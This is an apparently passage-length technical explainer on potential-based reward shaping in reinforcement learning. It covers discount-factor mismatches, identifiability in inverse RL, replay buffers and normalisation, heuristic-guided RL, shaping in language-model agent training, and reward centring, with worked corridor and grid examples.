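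The second observer's reward reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly at γ = 0.99, but an agent that uses this reward at the true γ of 0.5 will quit from every position except the last. Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong discount factors, described earlier, shows that such failures also occur outside the corridor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for observers who have the wrong transition probabilities, provided that the model of behaviour is unaffected by how reward is divided among an action's possible next states.

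Even the right γ leaves much of the reward open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that receives a bonus for randomness, so that it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and λ is the weight on randomness, every reward function that explains the behaviour has the form

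f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

The observer can choose any function v, and v will be the agent's value function under the resulting reward. The last two terms are matched shaping with the potential −v. In a task with n states, the agent's behaviour therefore leaves the n values of v undetermined.

Cao and colleagues note that many methods implicitly treat v as constant, as if the demonstrator cared only about the next reward. With v = 0, the inferred reward is λ log π(a|s), which is never positive. In an episodic task, this reward would act as a living penalty for an ordinary agent, which gets no bonus for randomness. If λ = 1 and the demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time, even that action has a reward of −0.105. At γ = 0.99, receiving that penalty at every step is equivalent to a bonus of about 10 for ending the episode.

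### What a second discount factor reveals

Shaping that matches one discount factor doesn't match another, so observing a second agent with the same reward but a different γ can reveal the shaping. For example, the robot with two benches had a γ of 0.999 and left the better bench only because the shaping used 0.99. A robot with a γ of 0.99 would stay there with or without that shaping, so someone who watches both robots can tell the two reward functions apart.

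Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant. They assume finitely many states and actions, a task that never ends, and an observer who knows the environment's transition probabilities, the discount factors and λ, and has watched long enough to know each policy exactly. The result also depends on the environment, because if actions never affected the next state, an agent would behave the same way at every γ and a second discount factor would add no information. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two discount factors in the same environment to be enough.

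The constant remains undetermined because it doesn't change behaviour in a continuing task at any γ below 1. A designer who wants to reuse the inferred reward in an episodic task would need other information to determine the constant. Knowing that the loop after the episode ends gives a reward of 0 would be enough, if the environment with that loop still meets the conditions for identification.

Observers rarely know anyone's discount factor exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers the discount factors along with the reward, trying values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. With only two experts in a toy task, for every pair of discount factors, some reward function reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full set of experts in each test environment, only the true discount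 factors allowed any reward function to fit.

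## Which discount factor is the agent's own in practice?

The agent's γ may be hard to identify, even for the person who built the training system. The invariance theorem assumes one fixed γ, but a real system may discount per video frame in one place and per decision in another, raise γ during training, or train with one value and report scores with another.

For shaping, the agent's discount factor is the one used in the learner's update, even if the configuration file lists a different γ. If the learner's target is the reward plus g times the estimated value of the next state, the matched shaping term is gΦ(s') − Φ(s).

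### Actions that last several steps

Agents that play video games often choose an action and repeat it for several frames before choosing again. Suppose γ applies to every frame and each decision lasts k frames. The learner then multiplies the value of the state after the decision by γᵏ. The shaping rewards of the k frames cancel in pairs as usual, so matched shaping for the whole decision is

γᵏΦ(s') − Φ(s)

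For k = 4 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961. If the designer leaves 0.99 in the formula, the shaping term has a horizon of 100 decisions, while the agent's horizon is about 25. The residual formula for mismatched shaping then gives a total error of about 0.75 times the discounted average potential.

Other systems discount once per decision. The code adds up the rewards of the four frames without discounting, and the learner multiplies the next value by 0.99. Here 0.99 is the right number for the shaping formula, but only if the code computes the shaping reward once per decision. If it computes one for every frame and adds up all four, the total is

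0.99Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₀) − 0.01 × [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + Φ(s₃)]

The last term does not cancel. If the potential stays near 12, this term is −0.36 per decision, or about −36 over an endless run. The order in which the code repeats actions and adds shaping can therefore turn neutral shaping into a large living penalty.

Some agents also choose among skills of varying length, such as walking to a door, and treat each as a single decision. Researchers call these skills options. The exponent k must then be the number of steps that the option actually took. With a fixed γ in the shaping formula, an option that earns no task reward on the way and ends in state s' after k steps is worth

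γᵏ[V(s') − Φ(s')] + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

if the shaping is correct from s' onwards. When the potential of s' is higher than its true value, the bracket is negative, and the agent does better to delay it by choosing a slower option.

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the position one step from the goal is worth 10, and its potential was 12 in the example of the agent that waits there. Suppose an agent three steps from the goal, where the potential is 8, can reach that position with either a two-step or a five-step option. Without shaping, the options are worth 8.1 and 5.9. With 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, they are worth 1.18 and 1.62, so the agent prefers the five-step option.

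### Training on one objective and scoring on another

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust a policy directly. They make an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it is better than the policy's average in that state. The exact gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode requires multiplying the update for step t by γᵗ. Most implementations still use γ to estimate advantages but drop this weight, because it would make an agent learn almost nothing from the later parts of long episodes. At γ = 0.99, the weight at step 500 is only 0.007.

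Matched shaping shifts a state's value and all its Q-values equally, so each advantage stays the same, and so does any weighted sum of advantages. The designer therefore only needs to shape with the γ used in the advantage estimate, whether or not the weight is dropped.

However, "optimal" may no longer mean the highest discounted return from the start. A policy that can choose freely in every state has the same best actions however the states are weighted. But suppose a policy can't tell two states apart and has to take the same action in both. Left is better by 1 in the first state, reached at step 0, and right is better by 2 in the second, reached at step 100. At γ = 0.99, the later gain is worth only 0.73 at the start, so going left gives the higher discounted return. Without the weight γᵗ, the later gain counts as the full 2, so the update favours right. This update doesn't maximise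 the undiscounted return either, because the advantages still discount everything that follows each action.

Many researchers also train an agent with discounting and then report its undiscounted total reward or success rate. Matched shaping preserves the policies that are optimal at the training γ, even if they score badly on those measures. In the corridor where quitting gives a reward of 1, an agent with γ = 0.5 should quit at the start, which scores 1 instead of the 10 it would get for reaching the goal, and quitting remains optimal after shaping with γ' = 0.5.

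To change what the agent aims for, the designer has to raise the γ in the learner. Setting γ' = 1 because the score is undiscounted can leave the agent short of the goal. With the potential that rises from 4 at the start to 12 just before the goal, quitting at the start now returns 1 − 4 = −3, walking to the goal returns 3.625, and stopping in front of it and waiting forever returns 3.75. The agent therefore waits instead of quitting, and its score falls from 1 to 0.

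### Stored rewards that go out of date

Many algorithms save past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each one several times. A saved reward that already includes shaping can go out of date. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers and reward normalisation among the parts of modern systems that affect whether the guarantees of shaping still hold.

When a designer raises γ during training, every transition saved earlier has a residual of (γ_old − γ_new)Φ(s'). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 without recomputing the saved shaping rewards would produce the error described earlier, −9 times the average potential, and it would fade only as new transitions replaced the old ones.

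A changing potential can do more damage, because the shaped rewards for two actions in the same state may subtract different values of Φ(s). Suppose the system learns its potential, and the potential one step from the goal rises from 0 to 12 during training. The buffer contains an old transition in which the agent quit there, with a shaped reward of 0 − 0 = 0, and a new one in which it entered the goal, with a shaped reward of 10 − 12 = −2. Quitting now looks better by 2, although it is actually worse by 10.

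The remedy is to save only the states and the task reward, and to recompute the shaping reward whenever the learner draws a transition from the buffer. If both Φ(s) and Φ(s') come from the current potential, and γ is the learner's current discount factor, all the transitions belong to one shaped task and the theorem applies to it.

The earlier rule for changing potentials pairs the new potential of s' with the old potential of s, so it relies on the learner processing steps in order. A replay buffer supplies transitions out of order, and by the time a transition is replayed, the learner's estimates may reflect a different potential.

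Recomputing the rewards doesn't immediately correct the learner's value estimates. If the potential of a state rises by 2, the correct values of all its actions fall by 2, and the estimates take time to adjust. Changing γ can also change which policy is optimal in the original task, and shaping matched to the new γ preserves only the new optimum.

### Scaling, centring and clipping

Training code often normalises rewards to a similar size across tasks. Dividing all rewards by a positive number σ doesn't change which policies are optimal. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s')/σ − Φ(s)/σ, which is matched shaping with the potential Φ/σ, and the task's own returns are all divided by σ.

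Subtracting the mean reward is an offset, so like reward centring, it leaves the best policy unchanged in a continuing task but can change it if episodes can end.

Even the safe kind of scaling can cause errors if σ changes and the replay buffer keeps the scaled rewards. Suppose quitting gives a reward of 3 and entering the goal gives 10. If σ was 1 when the code scaled and saved the first reward and 5 when it did so for the second, the buffer contains 3 for quitting and 2 for the goal. Saving the unscaled rewards avoids this.

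Some systems instead clip each reward, for example to between −1 and 1. Clipping after shaping breaks the cancellation because it changes rewards by different amounts. In the corridor, the potential one step from the goal is 12. From there, entering the goal gives a matched shaped reward of −2, and quitting gives −12. After clipping, both give −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal. Clipping the task reward before adding shaping keeps the shaping neutral, although the clipping may still change the task.

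### Lowering γ on purpose

A designer can also choose a mismatch deliberately. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) motivate this choice in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* with a weakness of potential-based shaping. A learner with a high γ still has to work out the long-term consequences of each action, even when the potential equals the optimal values and the next shaped reward alone identifies the best action.

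Their method lowers γ so that the learner has less to work out, and uses a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state, to replace what the shorter horizon leaves out. With a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1, the new reward and discount factor are

New reward = r + (1−λ)γE[h(s')]

New discount factor = λγ

At λ = 1 the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that.

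The heuristic term is the residual from mismatched shaping. Giving an agent with discount factor λγ the shaping reward γh(s') − h(s) adds

[λγh(s') − h(s)] + (1−λ)γh(s')

The bracketed term is matched shaping for that agent, so it doesn't affect the agent's best policy, and only the heuristic term remains. The method therefore has the same optimal policies as giving an agent with a discount factor lower than γ the shaping that is correct for γ.

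If the heuristic h is exactly the optimal value V*, the method has no bias. The next state contributes (1−λ)γV*(s') through the reward and λγV*(s') through the agent's own estimate, which add up to γV*(s'), as in the original task. With any other heuristic, the best policy may change.

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, let h be the heuristic value one step from the goal, with 0 after the episode ends. Entering gives 10, while waiting gives (1−λ)γh on every step. Waiting forever becomes the better choice when h is too high, and the limit depends on λ:

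| λ | Agent's discount factor | Weight on the heuristic | h above which waiting beats entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 12.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 21.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 121 |

The true value is 10, so at λ = 0 an overestimate of just over 11% is enough to stop the agent from finishing. At λ = 0.99, the heuristic would have to be about twelve times too high. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ as the agent gathers experience, so that it relies on the heuristic early in training and approaches the original task later. They save the raw transitions and compute the new rewards with the current λ, which avoids outdated rewards.

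They also warn against simply lowering γ in an algorithm that maximises the return from the starting states. At λ = 0, such an algorithm would optimise only the first action of each episode. Their method still collects trajectories of the length set by the original γ, and uses the lower discount factor only when it updates the policy.

An example with a chain of ten cells shows that a heuristic can be useful without being accurate. At γ = 0.9, the best policy always moves right, past a penalty. With the discount factor halved and no heuristic, the agent is too short-sighted to do this. Cheng and colleagues then used the values of a policy that moves at random as the heuristic, and the agent recovered the best policy at λ = 0.5. It failed to do so with the short-sighted policy's values. The random policy's values are lower at the starting cell than the short-sighted policy's, but they follow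 the same trend along the chain as the optimal values.

The method also sped up several standard algorithms on simulated robots and games with computer-generated levels, according to the paper. These results concern learning from limited experience, where a small bias can be worth accepting. They don't show that the best policy stayed the same.

### Language-model agents

Developers often train language model agents without discounting, for example when a model operates a website over a series of turns and receives a reward at the end if it succeeds. At γ = 1, the matching shaping term is the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). The theorem then requires every episode to end, which a limit on turns or tokens ensures. The potential must still be 0 at the end of the episode.

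If the learner discounts, the designer has to check what unit of time γ applies to. A γ of 0.9999 per token is about 0.98 over a turn of 200 tokens, so shaping between turns would need a γ of 0.98. Lowering γ to shorten a model's reasoning, as Ayoub and colleagues did, also creates a mismatch if the shaping reward is an undiscounted difference in potential.

Many of these systems use group-based training, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the learner scores each attempt by how far its total reward is above or below the group's average. Undiscounted matched shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every total, so subtracting the average removes it. To benefit from the potential, a method has to use the changes in potential to score individual steps.

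Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a method called MiRA to train agents to use websites. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, train agents on text-based household tasks and online shopping. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train models to write mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check.

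| Method | Discount in the potential difference | Discount in the learner | Where the difference enters | Strict invariance claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.9 | Reward | No, but the paper expects no bias against completing the task |
| PGPO (Zheng and colleagues) | 1 by default | 0.95 | Separate advantage | No |
| Proof-step rewards (Kim and Yun) | 1, in the theoretical account | None, since it doesn't add up step rewards | Separate advantage | No |

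### Progress rewards for web agents

MiRA splits each task into subgoals and trains a network to estimate progress P, a number from 0 to 1. It adds 0.3 × [P(s') − P(s)] to the reward at each step, which implies a discount factor of 1, but the learner uses 0.9. This mismatch by itself is fairly mild because the potential 0.3P never exceeds 0.3. The residual is at most 0.03 per step, or a discounted total of 0.3 over an endless run, compared with a reward of 1 for success.

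Matching the discount factors wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the potential is meant to reach 1, not 0, at the end of a successful run, and an agent that fails keeps the reward it earned for progress. If the network tracked progress exactly, an agent that completed three of four subgoals in its first three steps and then failed would have a discounted return of 0.20. An agent that succeeded on its twentieth step, by a route that registered no progress until the end, would get only 0.18. Such routes may exist, since in a test of the subgoals about 40% of successful runs had not completed all of them.

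MiRA's advantage estimate also departs from the theorem because it combines shaped rewards with values from a main value network trained on success alone. In the one-step part of the estimate, the next state's value doesn't include the −Φ(s') term that would cancel the shaping reward, so the shaping reward remains even if γ' equals γ.

The paper is not entirely consistent about whether its method preserves the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues say that they follow a practical approach that gives up strict invariance, but they also write that the progress network "does not bias the optimal policy away from true task completion". Their proof of invariance applies only when the shaping term in the reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

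Their experiments suggest that the size of the bonus matters. On a validation set, the success rate was 30.9% without shaping, 36.4% with a weight of 0.3 and 25.5% with a weight of 0.8. They attribute the drop to agents pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task. With a weight of 0.3, a 12-billion-parameter model completed 43.0% of 165 test tasks, compared with 35.1% for the same model trained with an earlier method. They did not vary the discount factor in the shaping reward in any of the experiments.

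### Potentials that feed an advantage

PGPO addresses the problem that every step of a failed attempt gets the same blame. It looks at eight attempts at a task, finds the states that several of them visited, and sets each state's potential to the average discounted return that followed those visits. In one failed attempt to put a heated mug in a cabinet, opening the cabinet led to a state from which other attempts had succeeded, so the potential rose by 0.70. Walking away to a countertop lowered it by 0.20.

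The method then compares each difference with those of the other actions the model took in the same state, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It adds the result to an advantage based on the attempt's own return. Zheng and colleagues say they use the potentials as a training signal, not as a reward change that preserves the best policy.

With a discount factor of 0.95 in the potential difference, success was 92.1% on familiar household tasks and 87.1% on unfamiliar ones. With a discount factor of 1, it was 93.0% and 88.7%. The gap is probably variation between training runs, because the normalisation removes this discount factor almost entirely and the learner gets nearly identical signals in both settings. All the actions in a comparison start from the same state, so subtracting the mean removes −Φ(s), and dividing by the standard deviation removes the γ in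 front of Φ(s').

The discount factor on the returns does matter, as another of their experiments illustrates. They trained agents with an earlier group-based method and changed the reward for failure from 0 to −10. Success on familiar tasks fell from 90.2% to 50.5%. With undiscounted totals, normalisation would have cancelled this change, which only stretches and shifts the two possible outcomes. But the method also compares individual steps by their discounted returns, with a factor of 0.95. In a failed attempt of 50 steps, the first step now gets −0.81 and the last gets −10, so a step can look better just because it came earlier. They didn't test whether this caused the drop.

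Kim and Yun take their signal from Lean, which can check each step of a proof. Every step in a correct proof gets 1. In a failed proof, each step before the first error gets −0.05, and every step from the error onwards gets −0.1. They point out that when γ = 1 and the proof is finite, any such sequence of values can be written as differences in a potential. The potential can be found by setting it to 0 at the end of the proof and working backwards.

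This construction works for any rewards, so it can't establish invariance. It also gives one state several potentials, but the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. For example, a correct four-step proof implies a starting potential of −4, while a failed attempt at the same theorem with two good steps and two bad ones implies 0.3. Kim and Yun don't claim optimality and offer the potential as a way to interpret their rewards.

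The method uses each step's reward, minus the group's average success rate, to adjust only that step. If it added the rewards up, a correct proof would earn more the more steps it had, just as an agent with a survival bonus earns more the longer it survives. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 59.2% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard test set, compared with 57.9% when trained on the final outcome alone and 57.5% when trained on the summed step rewards.

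## If an offset leaves the best policy alone, does it still affect learning?

Invariance results compare policies by their true returns. An agent in training has only estimates of those returns, which usually start near 0 and improve gradually. Two reward functions with the same best policy can therefore lead to very different behaviour until the estimates are accurate, and training may stop long before then.

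Suppose a machine runs forever and has two levers. Lever A gives 1 per pull and lever B gives 2. An agent with γ = 0.9 starts with an estimate of 0 for each lever and always pulls the one with the higher estimate. After each pull, it moves that lever's estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. If it tries A first, A's estimate rises to 0.1, and the agent never tries B.

If we add −3 to every reward, the first pull of A gives −2, so its estimate falls to −0.2 and the agent tries B next. It switches between the levers for a while and then settles on B. The offset didn't change which lever is better, but only the agent with the offset found the better one.

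### Shaping as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) explains how shaping affects the estimates in Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. The note compares a Q-learning agent that receives matched shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose estimates start higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

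Suppose the second agent's estimates are still higher by exactly Φ(s) at some point in training. Both agents then take the same step from s to s' and compare their estimates with what happened. The errors they correct are

First agent: r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Second agent: r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Taking Φ(s') out of the maximum in the second line gives the first line. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap of Φ(s) remains at every later step.

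The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so the agents also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values. The usual rules meet this condition, such as taking the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one otherwise. The potential must also stay fixed and be 0 at terminal states, and the agents must learn from the same experiences.

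The discount factors must also be equal. If they differ, the second agent would need an extra reward of (γ' − γ)Φ(s') on every step to match the first. This difference doesn't fade as the agent learns, unlike a wrong starting estimate.

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the position one step from the goal had a potential of 12 in several examples. An agent whose value estimates start at 0 gets a shaped reward of 10 − 12 = −2 when it enters the goal from there. An unshaped agent whose estimates for that position start at 12 gets 10, 2 less than its estimate. In both cases, entering the goal then looks worse than waiting or quitting, so the agent tries those next.

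When the agent keeps a table of Q-values, Wiewiora suggests simply setting their initial values, and warns that a poor potential can slow learning. If the initial values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. In a deterministic environment, starting them too high reduces this to polynomial time.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the starting estimates don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so every best action had a shaped reward of 0 and every other action a negative one. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. An agent that started at 0 learned quickly but took longer to become reliable, because untried actions still looked as good as the best ones. Starting just below 0 solved this. (The paper prints the value as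 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

The reason lies in the first update. If all estimates start at Q₀, the target for a newly tried action is its shaped reward plus γQ₀. The estimate rises only if

shaped reward > (1−γ)Q₀

At γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = −1, the right-hand side is −0.05, so the agent raises its estimate even for a slightly bad action and may keep repeating it. At Q₀ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.05, so the agent lowers its estimate even for the best action.

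### Why a negative offset encourages exploration

In a continuing task, an offset c is the same as matched shaping with the constant potential −c/(1−γ). By Wiewiora's result, an agent that receives the offset and starts with value estimates of 0 learns exactly like one that receives no offset and starts with estimates of −c/(1−γ). A negative offset therefore makes the agent optimistic about untried actions, and a positive one makes it pessimistic. On the machine with two levers, the offset of −3 was equivalent to starting the estimates at 30, well above the true value of 20 for always pulling B.

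Raising γ makes this effect both larger and longer-lasting. The starting error grows with 1/(1−γ), and it also fades more slowly, because each target includes γ times another estimate with the same error. If all estimates are too high by the same amount, a round of updates with a learning rate of 0.1 removes only 0.1 × (1−γ) of the error:

| γ | Starting estimate equivalent to an offset of −1 | Rounds of updates to halve the error |
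|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 693 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,931 |

In *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (2022), Sun, Han and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, whose initial estimates are usually near 0. The equivalence is only approximate for these networks, because training on one state also changes the estimates for others. They tested both positive and negative offsets, with ten runs per setting.

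Pessimism can help when an agent learns only from recorded data. The agent can't test an action missing from the data, so overestimating that action is dangerous. In all of Sun and colleagues' experiments with recorded data, a positive offset improved learning and a negative one made it worse.

The researchers tested exploration on Mountain Car and four grid navigation tasks. An offset of −0.5 helped a standard deep Q-learning agent (DQN) explore. A popular bonus for visiting unfamiliar states made the same agent worse. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts as a positive offset on every step. When they subtracted 1 or 1.5 from the bonus to make it negative, the agent did better than it had without the bonus.

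Müller and Kudenko object that such offsets can change the best policy when episodes end. This matters less in a maze where only the goal ends the episode, since a negative offset still favours finishing. It matters more for Hopper, used in the experiments with recorded data. If the program ends the episode when Hopper falls, a positive offset also means that falling loses more reward, so better results may come partly from the changed task.

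### Small improvements that earn a penalty

Matched shaping can also give individual rewards the wrong sign. When the potential is positive, it penalises any improvement smaller than Φ(1−γ)/γ, and when the potential is negative, it rewards small declines. For Φ = 12, it penalises improvements below 1.33 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.12 at γ = 0.99. A higher γ reduces this problem but increases the effect of an offset.

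In the corridor, the positive potentials rise by 2 per step, so every advance before the goal earns a positive shaping reward. If the designer used smaller steps, so that the potential rose by only 1 per step, advancing from 11 to 12 at γ = 0.9 would earn 0.9 × 12 − 11 = −0.2. With negative potentials, moving back from −12 to −13 would earn 0.9 × (−13) + 12 = 0.3.

None of this affects the best policy, because later shaping rewards make up the difference. But an agent whose estimates start at 0 will lower its estimate of a good action after a penalty and may avoid that action for a long time.

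Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially. They use the potential eᶠ, where f is the designer's original guess and e is a base the designer chooses. Raising f by δ then earns a reward of eᶠ(γe^δ − 1). For a given base, the sign of this reward depends only on δ and γ, not on how high the potential is. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.95, any rise in f above about 0.015 earns a positive reward. If f runs from 0 to 1 across a 25-by-25 grid, one step towards the far corner raises it by about 0.021, so the step earns a positive reward.

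### Shifting the potential

The exponential potential gives the right signs only if the task's own rewards and the starting estimates don't interfere. A penalty of −1 per step, for example, can outweigh a small shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko correct for this with the constant shift of the potential described earlier, which adds some amount b to the reward on ordinary steps. If the task usually gives a reward of r per step, they choose

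b = (1−γ)Q₀ − r

After this shift, an ordinary step that leaves the potential unchanged no longer benefits from a mismatch between the task's reward and the starting estimates. For a reward of −1 per step and Q₀ = 0, the formula gives b = 1.

They tested the formula on a grid with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, training five agents per setting for 250,000 steps at γ = 0.95. When only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best route with the formula's b and failed with the other values tested. With a reward of −1 per step, again only the formula's b ever led to the best route within 250,000 steps. Some runs with that b still failed because the shift added a large reward whenever time ran out, as described in an earlier section.

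The method's drawback is that it adds b/(1−γ) to the last step's reward instead of b. At γ = 0.99 and b = 1, it adds 100 to that step's reward, whether the agent succeeds or fails.

Two experiments with DQN at γ = 0.99 show the cost and benefit in tasks with different endings. Both used ten runs per setting:

| | Cart Pole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track | −1 per step until the car reaches the top |
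| Potential | Higher when the pole is more upright | Higher when the car is faster |
| Shifts that worked | 0 and below, all better than no shaping | 0 and 1, with 1 the best |
| Shifts that failed | Above 0, with performance close to zero | The other values tested |

These results agree with the formula, under which b should be near −1 for Cart Pole and near 1 for Mountain Car. But the rewards at the end of an episode also favour these values. In Cart Pole, every ending before the time limit is a failure, so b = 1 gives the agent a reward of 100 for dropping the pole, while b = −1 gives it −100. In Mountain Car, b = 1 gives a reward of 100 for reaching the top. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of correcting ordinary steps. The time limit didn't seem to trap agents in Mountain Car as it did in the grid, and results varied little between runs with the successful shifts.

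### Centring rewards in tasks that never end

A designer who doesn't know the right offset can have the agent estimate it. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied agents that subtract an estimate of their average reward from every reward. In a continuing task, a policy's value in each state has three parts:

value = (average reward)/(1−γ) + relative value of the state + error

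The first part is the same in every state. The second measures how much better or worse it is to start in this state than in an average one. The error disappears as γ approaches 1. Only differences between values affect the agent's choices, so the first part doesn't help it choose actions, even though it can be far larger than the rest.

In one of their examples, a process moves through states A, B and C in a loop and earns 3 each time it goes from A to B. Its average reward is 1 per step. The values are:

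| γ | A, B and C without centring | A, B and C with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.1, 3.9, 4.9 | 1.1, −1.1, −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 11.1, 9.0, 10.0 | 1.1, −1.0, 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 101.0, 99.0, 100.0 | 1.0, −1.0, 0.0 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent without centring has to learn three numbers near 100 accurately enough to detect differences of 1 or 2. With centring, it learns the average once and the small differences separately.

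The simplest estimate of the average reward is a running average of the rewards received. This can mislead an agent that learns about one policy while following another, because the rewards come from the policy it follows. Naik and colleagues therefore also update the average with the same error that corrects the value estimates. If the average is off by k, all values shift by k/(1−γ). In a continuing task, this shift slows learning but leaves the best policy unchanged.

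Their main test was a queue in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priorities, depending on how many servers are free. Over 50 runs of 80,000 steps, Q-learning got worse at high discount factors, while the centred version kept its performance. The typical size of the learned values shows how much work centring saved:

| γ | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
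| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

The first two rows imply an average reward of about 2.7 per step, so the values at γ = 0.999 should have been near 2,700. After 80,000 steps, the value estimates of the agent without centring seem to have been only about halfway to that level.

Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queue task. The best policy was the same in all five versions, but the learning curves differed greatly for Q-learning without centring and were similar with it. In another task, where the agent catches falling fruit, plain Q-learning did well even at high discount factors until they subtracted 2 from every reward, and centring removed that difference too.

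Wan and colleagues tested centring with several deep learning algorithms on larger robot and Atari tasks. It improved performance in many tasks, maintained it in the others, and made the algorithms insensitive to offsets. Final performance still fell at high discount factors, though much less sharply than without centring. Large values therefore cause only part of the difficulty with high discount factors, and γ still needs tuning.

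Centring could also make it easier to change γ during training. With an average reward of 1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases ordinary values from about 100 to about 1,000. Centred values barely change, so the agent could adjust almost immediately. Naik and colleagues propose this as future work.

### Centring when episodes can end

Naik and colleagues warn against using their method unchanged in episodic tasks. If each step gives −1 until the agent reaches a goal, subtracting the average makes every reward 0, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal. De Asis and colleagues avoid this by correcting the last step, and they test experimentally whether centring then still speeds up learning.

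The first experiment used a 10-by-10 grid at γ = 0.9, with 100 runs for each method. One version gave a reward of −1 per step, and the other gave 1 at the goal and nothing before it. Episodes ended only at the goal, so both versions rank all policies in the same order. Centring helped substantially in the first version but made little difference in the second.

One explanation is that the estimates have to move further from 0 when each step gives a reward of −1. The best policy's values then run from −1 next to the goal to about −8.5 at the start. With a single reward at the goal, they run from 1 next to the goal to about 0.17 at the start, so centring has little to remove. In this second version, the best setting was also the slowest rate tested for learning the offset, which nearly switches centring off.

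Both methods did better with a reward of −1 per step than with a reward only at the goal. De Asis and colleagues suggest that exploration was harder when the only reward was at the goal. This fits the equivalence between reward offsets and starting values, because a penalty on each step makes untried actions look better than those the agent has already tried.

The larger experiments used algorithms that learn from each step once, without a replay buffer, at γ = 0.99. Each method had 30 runs per task:

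| Tasks | Centring helped | Little or no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games | Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest, Space Invaders | Breakout |
| MuJoCo simulated robots | Ant, HalfCheetah | Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d |
| Robot arm reaching a target, −1 per step | Easy and hard versions | None |

Ant and HalfCheetah had the largest returns among the MuJoCo tasks, which supports the idea that centring helps most when values are far from 0. De Asis and colleagues also report that the centred version, when tuned, never did worse than the original. This is weaker than it sounds, because the two algorithms are identical when the offset's learning rate is 0. In these experiments they reported the best of six nonzero rates, so the results show what centring can achieve with tuning.

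### Navigation with a limited view

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* tests how much learning can vary between potentials that all satisfy the conditions for invariance, apart from a small effect of the time limit. The agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap, either in a wall or in a strip of lava that ended the episode. They saw only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around them and had no memory. Each trained with PPO for 3 million steps at γ = 0.99, with ten runs per setting and 160 in total.

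One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles, and another on the length of the shortest open path. Both were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The average success rates over the course of training were:

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 56% | 45% | 84% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 44% | 45% | 79% |
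| Wall, 7 by 7 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 94% | 82% | 65% |

The shortest-path potential helped with lava because the unshaped agents' main difficulty was finding the gap. Its advantage over no shaping was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential didn't help in any setting, and with a wall and the smaller view it slowed learning (p = 0.002).

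Shaping also made early training more dangerous, even though it is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The potentials were negative, so stepping into lava earned an immediate positive shaping reward. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%.

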